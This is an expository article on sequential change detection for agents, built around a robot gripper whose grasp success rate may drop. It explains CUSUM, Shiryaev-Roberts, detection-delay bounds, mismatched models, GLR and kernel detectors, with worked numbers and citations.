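# How agents tell a changed environment from noise and bad luck

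## Why can a single surprise not show that the world has changed?

Change detection is the problem of deciding, from observations that arrive one at a time, whether the process behind them has changed. Factories have long used it for quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists power networks, internet traffic, seismology and epidemics among its other uses. An agent that acts on a model of its surroundings faces the same problem, because the model is useful only while the surroundings behave as it describes. The problem is difficult because even a correct probabilistic model can leave the agent surprised quite often.

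### An agent with a probabilistic model

An agent here is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that operates a computer. At each moment the surroundings are in some state, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The transition kernel is a table or function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent has no direct access to the true kernel, so it works from its own version, the nominal model, which describes how the world behaves before any change.

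Suppose a robot gripper picks parts out of a bin. Under the nominal model, each grasp has a 90% chance of success, independently of earlier grasps. At some point a rubber pad may tear, after which each grasp has only a 60% chance of success. The moment of the tear is the change point, and the robot does not know whether or when it will come.

Suppose the gripper fails three times in a row. Under the nominal model, the probability that any three given attempts all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Yet a gripper that works normally will still average about nine separate runs of three or more failures in 10,000 attempts. If the success rate had dropped to 60%, the probability of three straight failures would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, which is 64 times higher. The robot should consider both facts when deciding whether something has changed.

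### Four sources of surprise

The most common source of surprise is noise, the variation that the nominal model already allows for. If a gripper normally fails one grasp in ten, a single failure doesn't show that anything has changed. A rare outcome, such as five failures in a row, differs from noise only in degree. Its probability under the model is 1 in 100,000, but a gripper that works for long enough will eventually fail five times in a row even if nothing has changed.

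A surprise can also come from a sensor error. A camera may report an empty gripper when the gripper is holding a part, then work again on the next attempt. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) makes the usual distinction between outliers and change points. It treats outliers as mainly measurement errors or very short shifts, and reserves "change point" for a moment after which the source of the data stays different for some time. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, likewise define novelty as a permanent shift, as opposed to one-off errors in sensing or transitions. They add that a lasting change may become apparent only after several actions, because the agent may not encounter it at once and transitions are uncertain.

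In drilling, sensor errors can look like lasting changes. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, describe a probe that measures the surrounding rock as it descends a borehole. The readings jump when the probe passes from one layer of rock to the next, and the operator wants to know about those jumps immediately to adjust the drill. The probe also malfunctions for short spells and gives very low readings. Most existing methods could not distinguish these malfunctions from changes in the rock, and most published analyses of this data set had used a version with the malfunctions removed.

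Fearnhead and Rigaill cap the influence of any one reading. Their method divides the data into segments so as to minimize the total misfit plus a penalty β for each change point. If a single reading can add at most K to the misfit, a new segment can lower this total only if it contains more than β/K readings. Without the cap, the method would always give a sufficiently extreme reading its own segment. With it, the method will probably mistake a genuine change for a few outliers if the change lasts for less than this minimum length.

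None of the gripper's failures is more extreme than another, so the robot can't overreact to one wild reading. But this also means that a camera error and a real failed grasp look identical in the record.

How an agent should respond to a surprise depends on its cause, and people seem to understand this. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, had participants place a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In some blocks of trials, the cannon kept a fixed aim but occasionally switched to a new one. In other blocks, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional stray ball landed anywhere on the circle. A ball far from the shield is equally surprising in both kinds of block, but it is worth following only if the cannon has re-aimed. Participants adjusted more to surprising balls in blocks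 where the cannon could re-aim, and less in blocks with stray balls. The P300, an electrical brain response to unexpected events, increased after surprising balls in both kinds of block, so it reflected the surprise and not its cause. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same pattern of behaviour, which was more pronounced in the participants who predicted best.

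However, the ideal learner that Nassar and colleagues used for comparison was given the kind of block it was in as part of its calculations. A robot that has just dropped three parts doesn't have that information.

### Refutation and evidence

Suppose the nominal model were deterministic, so that every entry in the transition kernel was 0 or 1 and every grasp was certain to succeed. One failed grasp would then contradict the model, just as one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. No number of black ravens can prove that claim, and Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, however, he distinguished this logic from scientific practice, and accepted that measurement error can make an observation seem to conflict with a theory when it doesn't. Similarly, a robot with an unreliable camera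 may have a deterministic model of grasping that rules out failures, but its model of the camera should still allow for reports of failure.

With a 90% success rate, no finite sequence of outcomes can logically refute the nominal model, because the model gives every such sequence a positive probability. A hundred failures in a row are extremely unlikely, with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but still possible. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) addresses the general problem that random samples are logically consistent with every statistical hypothesis under consideration. Popper suggested that scientists decide to treat highly improbable events as ruled out. But he also asked where "high improbability" begins, and nobody has given an answer entirely free of arbitrariness.

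Genin avoids this problem by dropping the demand for infallibility. Under one of the paper's definitions, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for every error rate α, however small, there is a method whose chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is at most α at each sample size. If the hypothesis is false, the method's chance of rejecting it must also approach certainty as the data accumulate. "This coin is fair" and "this gripper succeeds 90% of the time" are both falsifiable in this sense. But the bound applies to each sample size separately, so a robot that checks its record after every grasp has a new chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis each time.

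An agent also can't detect a change by asking whether its whole record was improbable, because every long record is. Ten is the most likely number of failures in 100 grasps under the nominal model, but the probability of any particular sequence with ten failures is less than 1 in 100 trillion.

The traditional solution is to name the test event in advance. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) calls this Cournot's principle. If an event specified beforehand has probability α under a model, and it happens, then 1/α measures the evidence against the model. Suppose a robot's model gives three failed grasps in a row a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the robot predicts that the next three grasps will fail, and they do, the score against the model is 1,000. The robot can't claim that score if it notices the failures afterwards and then works out how unlikely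 they were.

Shafer prefers to think of the test as a bet. A bettor stakes one unit, at the model's own odds, on the next three grasps all failing, and receives 1,000 units if they do. But a bettor who makes many separate bets has to report the losses as well as the wins. In 10,000 attempts, the bettor can make 3,333 such bets. If the gripper is healthy, about 3.3 of them will win on average, returning about 3,333 units on the 3,333 staked. The bettor breaks even on average, so the few large wins are not evidence that the gripper has changed.

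### Weighing the evidence

The robot needs to know how probable the data are under the nominal model and how probable they would be if the world had changed. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under the changed model divided by its probability under the nominal one. Xie and colleagues cite a classic result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which explains why this ratio is central. Among all tests between two fully specified hypotheses with a given false positive rate, the one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold misses the fewest real effects.

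For the gripper, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a success has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Since the grasps are independent, the ratios multiply. Three failures give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and eleven successes in a row would then bring the product back below 1. The record of 100 grasps with ten failures is very improbable when taken alone, but it is nearly seven billion times more probable under the nominal model than under the changed one.

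The odds that the pad has torn depend on both the ratio of 64 and how often pads tear, which Bayesian methods express as a hazard rate. The ratio alone therefore does not make the odds 64 to 1.

It is easier to add than to multiply, so statisticians usually take logarithms. With natural logarithms, each failure adds 1.39 to the total and each success subtracts 0.41. After a drop to 60%, the average contribution per grasp is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, which comes to about 0.31. This average is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), and it measures how fast evidence for a change builds up. In general, if f₀ is the distribution of observations before the change and f₁ the distribution after it,

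D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) · log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. While the gripper is still healthy, the average contribution is 0.1 × 1.39 − 0.9 × 0.41, or about −0.23. The running total therefore drifts downwards before a change and upwards after it. CUSUM, the best-known change detector, exploits exactly this turn.

The average evidence from one grasp is 0.31 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), which multiplies the likelihood ratio by less than 1.4. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to language models, treating the point at which a model starts to make things up as a change point. Its estimate is about 3.5 nats per token (a word or a piece of one), so a token carrying the average evidence multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 33. How much a single surprise can show is therefore a matter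 of degree, and one observation can be close to decisive if it is nearly impossible under the nominal model and quite likely under the changed one. A failed grasp is much weaker evidence because it happens one time in ten even when nothing has changed.

The robot has to decide from its evidence when to give an alarm. A false alarm is one given when no change has happened, and the detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. The simplest rules for the gripper give an alarm after a fixed number of failures in a row. Requiring more failures makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay.

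| Failures in a row that trigger the alarm | Average attempts until a false alarm, at 90% success | Average attempts until the alarm, after a drop to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 110 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 24 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 63 |

A robot that treats one failure as proof of a change detects a torn pad almost at once, but it also stops work every ten attempts when the pad is intact. Requiring each additional failure in a row makes false alarms at least ten times rarer and the delay roughly three times longer. These rules waste evidence because they discard all earlier failures after a single success. Better rules exist, but none removes the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

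### What counts as a change?

So far, a change has meant a drop in one known number, but people who build agents for open-ended settings need a more general definition. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on such agents, called SAIL-ON. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, the programme defined novelty as any situation that breaks a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the outside world. Under this definition, novelty depends on what the agent believes, so a badly informed robot would often encounter it even in a world that had never changed.

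*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) begins with cases that are hard to fit into any simple definition of novelty. In one, a noticeable change makes no difference to the agent's task. In another, a change hurts the agent's performance, but the agent cannot directly perceive it. In a third, the world has stayed the same, but a random sensor error has put the agent in a state it did not expect.

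Their framework separates the state of the world from what the agent observes of it. A perceptual operator, meaning the sensors plus any processing of their signals, turns world states into observations. The framework then requires a dissimilarity measure D, which takes two world states and returns a number that is zero or greater, and a threshold δ. If E is the set of world states the agent has encountered so far, a new state w′ is a world novelty when

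min D(w, w′) > δ, taking the minimum over all w in E.

This means the new state must differ by more than the threshold from everything in the agent's past. An observation novelty meets the same condition, but the measure compares sensor readings. An agent novelty is an input that the agent flags as new or cannot match to any state it knows. Boult and colleagues also measure regret, which is how much worse the agent's action turned out than the best available one.

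Each of the hard cases now has its own name. The sensor error in an unchanged world is a "faux" novelty, because only the observation is new. A change that does not show up in the observations is "imperceptible". A change the agent fails to flag is "ignored", and one that does it almost no harm is "managed".

Boult and colleagues tried the scheme on CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. They measured the dissimilarity between two worlds by prediction error, which is how far apart the next observations are when both worlds start from the same observed state and the agent takes the same action. When they changed the strength of the push, an agent that still assumed the old strength made worse predictions the further the true value moved, but within reasonable limits it balanced the pole just as well as before. A steady sideways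 force on the cart worsened both its predictions and its balancing. A change can therefore surprise an agent without harming its performance, so an agent that monitors only its score will miss some changes that its predictions would reveal.

The gripper is an awkward case for this framework because a failed grasp after the pad tears looks like any failed grasp before it. Its dissimilarity to past experience is zero, as is that of each later outcome. Boult and colleagues count a shift in probabilities as a world novelty, even if no new object or event has appeared, as long as the description of the world includes those probabilities. But only an oracle with access to the true state of the world can apply that test. The robot sees only outcomes, not its success rate, so it has to compare whole stretches of its record.

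Boult and colleagues leave the threshold to the task and the user. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to hand-set thresholds in general because choosing one takes at least some implicit foreknowledge of the anomalies to come, and novelties are by definition unanticipated. The objection is fair for detection delay, since a robot that does not know how far its success rate will fall cannot work out how long it will take to notice the change. But false alarms happen in the unchanged world, which the nominal model describes. If that model is right, the robot can calculate their rate for any threshold without knowing anything about the change.

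## How quickly can a change be detected for a given rate of false alarms?

Suppose the agent knows how the world behaves before and after a change, but not when the change happens. The robot, for instance, knows both success rates, 90% and 60%, but still has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Statisticians have studied this case for almost a century and have found a limit on how fast any detector can be when false alarms are rare. The limit matters in harder cases too, because an agent that knows less about the change cannot expect to do better.

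### Three detectors

The oldest detector comes from factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, where Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and looked for any that fell outside fixed limits. In its general form, the Shewhart chart computes the log likelihood ratio of the latest observation alone and gives an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Xie and colleagues describe ignoring earlier observations as information loss, but they also cite a result that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart has the highest chance of catching a change on the first observation after it.

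A grasp has only two outcomes, so a Shewhart chart for the gripper can do little except give an alarm at every failure, which means a false alarm every ten attempts on average. The robot could instead group its attempts into batches of ten and give an alarm when at least five in a batch fail. It would then average about 6,100 attempts between false alarms, and would need about 27 attempts to detect a pad that tore at the start of a batch. But it would still judge each batch without using the results of earlier ones.

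E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which dates from 1954, keeps the useful part of the past. It holds a single number W, which starts at zero, and updates it after every observation X:

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + log( f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ) ) ).

The detector gives an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

CUSUM relies on the running total changing direction. The total falls by about 0.23 per grasp on average while the gripper is sound and rises by about 0.31 after the tear. It must drift downwards before the change, whatever the two success rates are. For a sound gripper, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The logarithm of a varying quantity averages less than the logarithm of its mean, so the log likelihood ratio averages less than log 1 = 0. The same argument with the two models swapped shows that the total must drift upwards after the change.

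Without the reset to zero, a long healthy period would delay detection of a later change. After 1,000 sound grasps, the plain sum would be about −226, and a torn gripper would need more than 700 attempts just to bring it back to zero. The reset also makes W equal to the largest total that any starting point in the record would give, so the last time W was zero serves as an estimate of the change point.

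Each failure raises W by 1.386 and each success lowers it by 0.405, so it takes four successes to cancel one failure. If the threshold is 9.21, six failures in a row bring W from zero to 8.32, and a seventh takes it past the threshold. Twelve failures scattered over thirty attempts are also enough, because 12 × 1.386 − 18 × 0.405 = 9.34. A 60% success rate produces twelve failures in thirty attempts on average. A rule that triggers only after four failures in a row might not trigger on the same record.

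The Shiryaev-Roberts detector replaces CUSUM's best starting point with a sum over all of them. Its statistic R also starts at zero, and

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ).

R can be understood as the fortune of a bettor who adds one unit before every grasp and stakes everything on the outcome at the nominal model's odds. If the first three grasps fail, the fortune grows to 4, then 20, then 84. If the gripper is sound, the bets are fair, so after n attempts the bettor has put in n units and holds n units on average. If the robot raises an alarm when R reaches 10,000, the bettor must on average have put in at least 10,000 units by then, so a sound gripper will average at least 10,000 attempts before a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, prove this bound in essentially this way.

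### Measuring false alarms and delay

The average run length (ARL) is the mean time until a false alarm in an unchanged world, but a false alarm can come much earlier. With the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold at 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first m attempts is at most m/10,000, or 10% for the first 1,000 attempts. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) states this bound for a much wider class of detectors. A user who cares about particular periods can instead limit the chance of a false alarm in every window of m observations. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) notes that Tze Leung Lai showed this is stronger than a requirement on the ARL, for a suitable m.

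Detection delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change happens and on the outcomes just before it. Four unlucky failures shortly before the tear would leave CUSUM at 5.55, more than halfway to its threshold, while a run of successes would leave it at zero. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Gary Lorden's work, that no detector with a required ARL has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. Theorists therefore look for the detector with the shortest worst-case average delay.

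Lorden's criterion, from 1971, takes the worst case over both the change point and the observations that precede it. Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the time of the last observation before the change. The criterion is then

the largest value, over all ν and all histories X₁, …, X_ν, of E_ν[ max(T − ν, 0) | X₁, …, X_ν ],

where E_ν is the average when the change comes straight after observation ν. Moshe Pollak's criterion, from 1985, takes the worst change point but averages over the histories in which the detector has not yet given an alarm:

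the largest value, over all ν, of E_ν[ T − ν | T > ν ].

Lorden's worst-case delay is never smaller than Pollak's. The two are equal for CUSUM because W never falls below zero, so detection is always slowest if W is at zero when the change happens. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that this makes the worst case easy to simulate, by having the change happen before the first observation.

Many statisticians have called Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, disagrees and argues that the two criteria suit different situations. Pollak's assumes that the time of the change is unrelated to the observations so far, while Lorden's allows any connection between them. If a part snags, the grasp may fail and the snag may also tear the pad, so the record contains some information about the cause of the change. Only Lorden's criterion covers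 such cases. Moustakides also warns that researchers usually pick the change point arbitrarily in simulations, which favours detectors designed for Pollak's assumption.

### The limit on speed

For either criterion, a detector's worst-case average delay satisfies

delay ≥ ( log ARL / D(f₁‖f₀) ) × (1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is an error that shrinks to zero as the required ARL grows. The agent must collect about log ARL nats of evidence, and the KL divergence is the rate at which evidence arrives. With an ARL of 10,000, the gripper needs 9.21 nats at 0.311 nats per attempt, or about 30 attempts.

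The bound holds because a sound gripper can produce any sequence of outcomes that a torn one can. If a detector has an ARL of 10,000, there must be some moment when its chance of a false alarm within the next m attempts is at most m/10,000. If the pad tears at that moment, an alarm becomes more likely only because the outcomes that trigger it do, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. After ten attempts the ratio is typically about 22 (e to the power 10 × 0.311), so a chance of at most 10 in 10,000 rises to only about 2%. After thirty attempts the ratio is typically above 11,000, and this argument no longer limits the chance of an alarm. Lai's proof, which Veeravalli and Banerjee outline, also accounts for fluctuations around these typical values.

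Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM reaches the bound as the ARL grows. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain the central step, which begins with any test whose probability of ever rejecting a sound gripper is at most α. An agent can start a fresh copy of this test before every attempt and raise an alarm as soon as any copy rejects. The ARL of the combined test is at least 1/α, and if the pad is torn from the start, the combined test is on average at least as quick as a single copy. In CUSUM, each copy adds up log likelihood ratios until they reach log(1/α), so a threshold of log 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000.

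In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at every ARL, as long as its threshold gives that ARL exactly. In 1998 Lai extended the lower bound to Pollak's criterion, which showed that CUSUM is also optimal under that criterion in the limit of rare false alarms. His bound also covers dependent observations if the average log likelihood ratio settles to a constant after the change and some further conditions hold. This constant replaces the KL divergence. The extension to dependent observations matters for agents because what an agent sees next usually depends on its current state.

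The exact optimum under Pollak's criterion took much longer to find. Pollak showed in 1985 that a Shiryaev-Roberts detector with a suitably random starting value comes arbitrarily close to the optimum as the ARL grows. Later work found that a well-chosen fixed starting value does equally well in the limit. For a finite ARL, exact solutions existed only for special cases until Tajer (2026) solved the general problem for independent observations in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*.

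Tajer describes a detector by the probability, for each possible history, that it has not yet given an alarm. The ARL is then a simple sum, and a cap on the average delay becomes a set of linear constraints. One can therefore compute the longest achievable ARL for any cap, and the smallest cap that allows the required ARL is the exact optimum. In practice the calculation stops after a finite number of observations, with an error that shrinks as that number grows. The resulting detectors resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, except that the amount the bettor adds and the alarm threshold can both vary over time.

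The classical detectors are therefore not always optimal. Suppose a failure rate rises from 25% to 50%. With an ARL of 2, the best possible delay under Pollak's criterion is 1.5 attempts, but no Shiryaev-Roberts detector with a constant threshold can achieve a delay below 2, whatever its starting value. However, an ARL of 2 has little practical use, and the gap disappears by an ARL of 4. In numerical tests on changes in the mean of a normal distribution, with an ARL of 10, the new detectors improved on the best Shiryaev-Roberts variant by about 2% at most.

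One of Tajer's exact formulas fits the gripper, but only for an ARL of 10 or less. At an ARL of exactly 10, or one false alarm every ten attempts on average, the best rule is simply to give an alarm at the first failure, and the average delay is 2.5 attempts. Few robots could tolerate false alarms that often, and for longer ARLs the robot has to accumulate evidence.

### What the limit means for the gripper

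The approximate delay for each change is log ARL divided by the KL divergence. Each row assumes that the robot uses a detector built for the exact new success rate.

| Success rate after the change | KL divergence per attempt | Delay at an ARL of 10,000 | Delay at an ARL of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.311 | 30 | 44 |
| 70% | 0.154 | 60 | 90 |
| 80% | 0.0444 | 210 | 310 |
| 85% | 0.0122 | 750 | 1,130 |

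With CUSUM, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about 15 attempts to the delay in detecting a drop to 60%, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ARL. Rules that wait for several failures in a row add much more delay. Waiting for four failures in a row gives an ARL of 11,110 and takes 63 attempts to detect the torn pad, about twice as long as CUSUM.

Detection delay rises steeply as the change gets smaller. A drop of 5 percentage points is one sixth as large as a drop of 30, but it takes 25 times as long to detect. For small changes the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so halving the drop makes the delay nearly four times as long. No choice of threshold avoids this, so a robot that must notice a drop to 85% within 50 attempts will have to accept frequent false alarms or find a more informative measurement than success or failure.

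In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a series rose from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, while the standard deviation stayed at 1. The shift was invisible in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later, but with a threshold of 1 it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

The delays in the table are first-order approximations, whose relative error approaches zero only as the ARL becomes very large. They are also averages. With a threshold of 9.21, the gripper's delay has a standard deviation of about 15 attempts, so a delay of 15 or 45 would be ordinary.

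At an ARL of 10,000, the approximation still sets the threshold too high. W usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, so an alarm at a threshold of 9.21 takes more evidence than the formula accounts for. Corrections of the kind that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe put the true ARL of this CUSUM at about 90,000, with a delay of about 29 attempts. A threshold of about 7 would give an ARL close to 10,000 and shorten the delay to about 22. This does not contradict the lower bound, which is exact only in the limit. At the same ARL as the rule that judges batches of ten, CUSUM would need about 20 attempts, while the batch rule needs at least 27.

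The error is larger for a drop to 85%. In that case, W drifts down so slowly before any change that each rise above zero lasts for many attempts, so the detector has fewer separate chances to give a false alarm. A threshold of 9.21 produces an ARL of roughly a million. If the robot tunes the threshold to an ARL of 10,000, the delay falls from about 750 attempts to about 300, which is still about 14 times the delay for a drop to 60%. The approximation is much more accurate for the delay added by a higher ARL. With either calculation, going from an ARL of 10,000 to a million adds about 15 attempts for the large drop and about 375 for the small one.

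### Limiting the chance of ever giving a false alarm

A detector with a finite ARL will eventually give a false alarm if the world never changes. Some users want a stricter guarantee, such as a 99% chance that a sound gripper never causes an alarm. The Shiryaev-Roberts bettor adds a new unit before every attempt, so the fortune grows even when nothing has changed. Under the stricter guarantee, the bettor has only one unit to spread over all possible change points. Since the bets are fair, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%.

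Saha and Ramdas reserve the following share of the unit for a change that starts at attempt s:

πₛ = c / ( s × (log(es))² ),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and the constant c keeps the total at or below 1. These shares shrink only slightly faster than 1/s, but a late change still starts with a tiny stake that has to grow by a much larger factor. The delay becomes roughly

( log(1/α) + log(1/πₛ) ) / D(f₁‖f₀),

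where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. The second term grows roughly with the logarithm of the time of the change. Saha and Ramdas derive this extra cost for agents that know neither distribution in advance. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) also finds a delay proportional to the logarithm of the change time, divided by the KL divergence. In the experiments of *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), detectors with the stricter guarantee had significantly longer average delays than those that controlled only the ARL.

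With α at 1%, a pad that tears after 10,000 attempts would go unnoticed for about 60 more, and one that tears after a million attempts for about 80. The delay grows without limit as the tear comes later. The chance of a false alarm over an endless future can stay below 1% only if the chance in each later window shrinks towards zero, so the evidence required for an alarm keeps rising.

A robot with a limited working life can get a similar guarantee with a shorter delay. Suppose the gripper will make 10,000 attempts before someone replaces it. The chance of a false alarm over that period is at most the number of attempts divided by the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold, so a threshold of one million keeps it to at most 1%. The delay is then about 44 attempts, even if the pad tears near the end.

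## What if the agent does not know what the changed world looks like?

A robot usually has a long record of normal grasps and few or no examples of abnormal ones. It may know its normal 90% success rate well, but a torn pad, a worn motor or a new kind of part could each change that rate by a different amount. So far, we have calculated delays by assuming that the robot knows the new rate exactly. A detector built for the wrong new rate can take far longer to detect the change.

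### A detector built for the wrong change

A CUSUM built for a drop to 60% uses the same increments whatever the true success rate is. If the rate has really fallen to 85%, W changes on average by 0.15 × 1.386 − 0.85 × 0.405, or −0.137 per grasp, so it still drifts downwards, though more slowly than before the change. The drift turns positive only if the success rate falls below about 77%.

The general condition compares two distances. If g is the true distribution after the change and f₁ is the one the detector assumes, the average change in W is

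D(g‖f₀) − D(g‖f₁).

The true changed world must therefore be further from the nominal model than from the assumed one. For a drop to 85%, these distances are 0.012 and 0.149, so the condition fails. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) shows that when the first distance exceeds the second, the delay is at most about the threshold divided by their difference, in the limit of rare false alarms. It also shows that a wrong f₁ leaves the guarantee on false alarms intact. The proof of that guarantee requires only that the likelihood ratio average 1 in the unchanged world, which is true for any f₁.

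The table gives approximate delays for a CUSUM that assumes a new rate of 60% and uses a threshold of 9.21. Its true ARL is about 90,000. The last column gives the delays for detectors with the same ARL that assume the correct new rate.

| Success rate after the change | Average change in W per attempt | Delay if built for 60% | Delay if built for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.31 | 29 | 29 |
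| 70% | +0.13 | 57 | 52 |
| 75% | +0.04 | 110 | 80 |
| 80% | −0.05 | 350 | 160 |
| 85% | −0.14 | 2,900 | 470 |

When W has a negative drift, it reaches the threshold only if failures happen to cluster. The detection delay then grows as a power of the ARL instead of its logarithm. If the robot makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, it takes about 12 times longer to detect a drop to 85%, whereas a detector designed for that drop would need only about 375 more attempts.

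*Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2026) analyzes detectors that add up any function of the observations, as long as it averages below zero before the change and above zero after it. Just before a false alarm, the data in a CUSUM built for 60% typically look like grasps with a 60% success rate. Any other function also has a typical pattern of data before a false alarm, and the detector behaves as if it were designed for a changed world that produces that pattern. The further the true changed world is from that one in KL divergence, the slower the detection.

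The simplest remedy is to build the detector for the smallest drop that matters. A CUSUM built for a drop to 80%, again with an ARL of about 90,000, takes roughly 37 attempts to detect a drop to 60% and roughly 620 to detect a drop to 85%. It detects large drops a little more slowly but avoids the longest delays on small ones. But the robot still has to know that the change will lower its success rate.

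### Estimating the new model from the data

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) does not fix the new model in advance. After each observation, it tries every possible change point and every possible new model, and keeps the combination that fits the data best:

Gₙ = max over s and θ of Σ log( f_θ(Xᵢ) / f₀(Xᵢ) ), summing from i = s to n.

For the gripper, the detector scores a stretch of grasps by multiplying the number of grasps by the KL divergence between the observed success rate and 90%. A stretch with 12 failures in 30 attempts scores 9.3, and one with 150 failures in 1,000 scores 12.2. The same detector can pick up a large drop over a few grasps or a small drop over many.

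However, choosing the model after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence. After one failure, the best-fitting success rate is 0%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10. After one success, it is 100%, which gives 1/0.9, or 1.11. In an unchanged world, the ratio for a single grasp then averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2, when it should average 1. With a threshold of 9.21, four failures in a row trigger an alarm, and the ARL falls below 10,000. The robot has to raise the threshold, but it can no longer use the simple proof to work out by how much.

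The GLR is also slow to compute, because the number of possible change points grows with the length of the record. The usual solution is to search only a recent window. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) notes that this window must be at least as long as the detection delay, and that the computation per observation grows with the square of the window's length.

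Their alternative keeps the CUSUM update but estimates the new model from the last w observations, leaving out the current one:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁) + log( f_θ̂(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ) ), where θ̂ is the estimate from Xₙ₋w, …, Xₙ₋₁.

Because the estimate is fixed before the new outcome arrives, the likelihood ratio again averages 1 in an unchanged world. A threshold of log 10,000 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, as it does for an ordinary CUSUM. However, the robot must limit its estimated success rate to a range that excludes 100%. A short window often contains no failures, and an estimate of 100% would make the next failure count as infinitely strong evidence against a change. The analysis also requires the range to exclude the nominal rate.

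Estimation errors slow the detector down. With one unknown number and a window of w observations, the average evidence per observation after a change falls from D to about D − 1/(2w). A longer window gives better estimates but takes longer to fill with data from the changed world. Xie, Moustakides and Xie find that the best length is proportional to the square root of log ARL and inversely proportional to D, which the robot does not know because it depends on the size of the change. At an ARL of 10,000, their formula gives a window of about 7 attempts for a drop to 60% and about 175 for a drop to 85%.

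One suggestion is to run all window lengths up to some maximum W in parallel and raise the threshold by log W to compensate for the extra chances of a false alarm. With 200 windows, the threshold rises from 9.2 to 14.5, which adds about 17 attempts to the delay in detecting a drop to 60%.

### Comparing new data with old

The GLR and the window-limited CUSUM both need a formula for the possible new distributions. A robot that monitors camera images or force readings may not even have a formula for the old one. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, replace the likelihood ratio with a comparison between new observations and stored ones. Their detector uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two observations are. It takes the two latest observations, x and x′, draws two more, y and y′, from a store of normal data, and adds

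k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) − δ

to a running total that resets at zero. If nothing has changed, the first four terms cancel on average and the total drifts down by δ. After a change they average d², the squared distance between the old and new distributions as measured by the kernel. The total then drifts up only if d² is greater than δ.

For success-or-failure data, suppose the similarity is 1 for matching outcomes and 0 otherwise. The squared distance is then twice the square of the difference in success rates, which is 0.18 for a drop to 60% and 0.005 for a drop to 85%. With δ at 0.01, the detector's total would rise after the first change but not after the second. With a small enough δ, the total would rise after either change, but it would fall more slowly in an unchanged world, so the robot would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

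Flynn and Yoo tested the method on simulated vectors of four numbers. It detected a shift in the mean quickly, but took much longer to detect a change from a normal to a uniform distribution with the same mean and variance, even though they used a smaller δ for that test. The method needs no description of the change, but the kernel determines which changes it detects quickly.

### Betting against the nominal model

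E-detectors (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) start from the nominal model, which the agent does know. They extend the betting argument behind the Shiryaev-Roberts detector to cases where the agent has no likelihood ratio.

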